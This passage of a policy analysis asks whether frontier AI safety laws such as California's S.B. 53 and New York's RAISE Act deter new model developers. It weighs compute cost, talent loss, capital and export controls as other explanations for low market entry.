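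A small gap between the best open-weight model and the leading models means at least one developer can follow the leaders closely, but it doesn't measure how many firms enter the market. Suppose ten firms would release open-weight models without a safety law, and a law drives out all but the best. The gap would stay the same, although customers would have lost nine suppliers. Without the law, the gap might also have been smaller, or more firms might have followed the leaders.

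Regulation could even narrow the gap by slowing the leaders. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI is developing models "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. If a safety duty led OpenAI to delay releasing those models, open-weight developers would appear to catch up without having improved.

The leading American laboratories mostly sell access to closed models, so they have commercial reasons not to release their best weights. The large number of Chinese models among the close followers is therefore weak evidence that American laws hold back open-weight developers. The progress of American start-ups would be a better test, but most of them are exempt from S.B. 53's main duties.

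### Surveys and investment data

No one seems to have surveyed a representative sample of start-ups about how the frontier safety laws affected them. Researchers also don't seem to have compared venture investment before and after S.B. 53 or the EU's systemic-risk duties, as they have for the GDPR.

The nearest substitute is what founders and investors say in public. At the San Francisco events in October 2026, they welcomed the White House's hands-off approach. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose head advises President Trump on science and technology, organised many of these events, according to Broadband Breakfast. People who attend an investor's events are likely to share its views, and founders who had given up would not have been there. The speakers also praised federal policy, so their optimism doesn't show what they thought of California's S.B. 53, which was in force at the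 time.

Total investment in AI would also be a poor measure of the laws' effect on market entry. A PitchBook research director said at an event that government spending had drawn a lot of capital into defence technology. That money could raise the total even if safety laws had deterred some investors from backing model developers. A useful study would have to separate firms that train large models from those that build products on them.

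Some claims about harm to innovation come from companies the laws would bind. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta lobbied against S.B. 1047, arguing that it was too broad and could hinder innovation. Meta then opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also produced the $600 billion estimate of what preemption would save. The Future of Life Institute also has an interest, since it campaigns for stricter AI rules. Neither side's claims replace data on how many firms entered the market.

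### Other explanations for low entry

Few new developers reach the frontier, but there are several possible reasons besides safety law. Each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Computing cost | Start-ups struggle everywhere, including where there is no safety law; rich companies can still enter |
| Shortage of talent | Promising firms lose their teams to larger ones |
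| Lack of capital | Entry falls when investors retreat, whatever the local rules |
| Export controls | Chinese developers train smaller models or use domestic chips |
| Safety law | Developers stay just below the thresholds or out of the places with the strictest rules |

The evidence is strongest for computing cost as a barrier to entry. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of that increase came before S.B. 53 took effect.

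New entrants also face fast-growing computing requirements. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a firm that needs two years to raise money, hire staff and train a model will have to plan for a training run 25 times as large as today's. Growth at that rate would deter most entrants even if compliance were free.

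A developer can stop competing at the frontier because it loses its staff. Inflection passed 10^25 training operations in 2023, but left the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff, including its chief executive, in March 2024. The EU had not yet enacted the AI Act, and California had not passed a frontier law, so neither can explain Inflection's exit.

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Three Chinese developers still trained models using more than 10^25 operations, and Huawei trained its model on its own chips. None was known to have passed 10^26 by mid-2025. Export controls may explain this, but so may cost, since most American developers weren't known to have passed 10^26 either.

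Raising capital could become the main obstacle to market entry if investors lose confidence in AI. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If funding collapsed in 2027, entry would fall as New York's law took effect, and anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the fall to the law.
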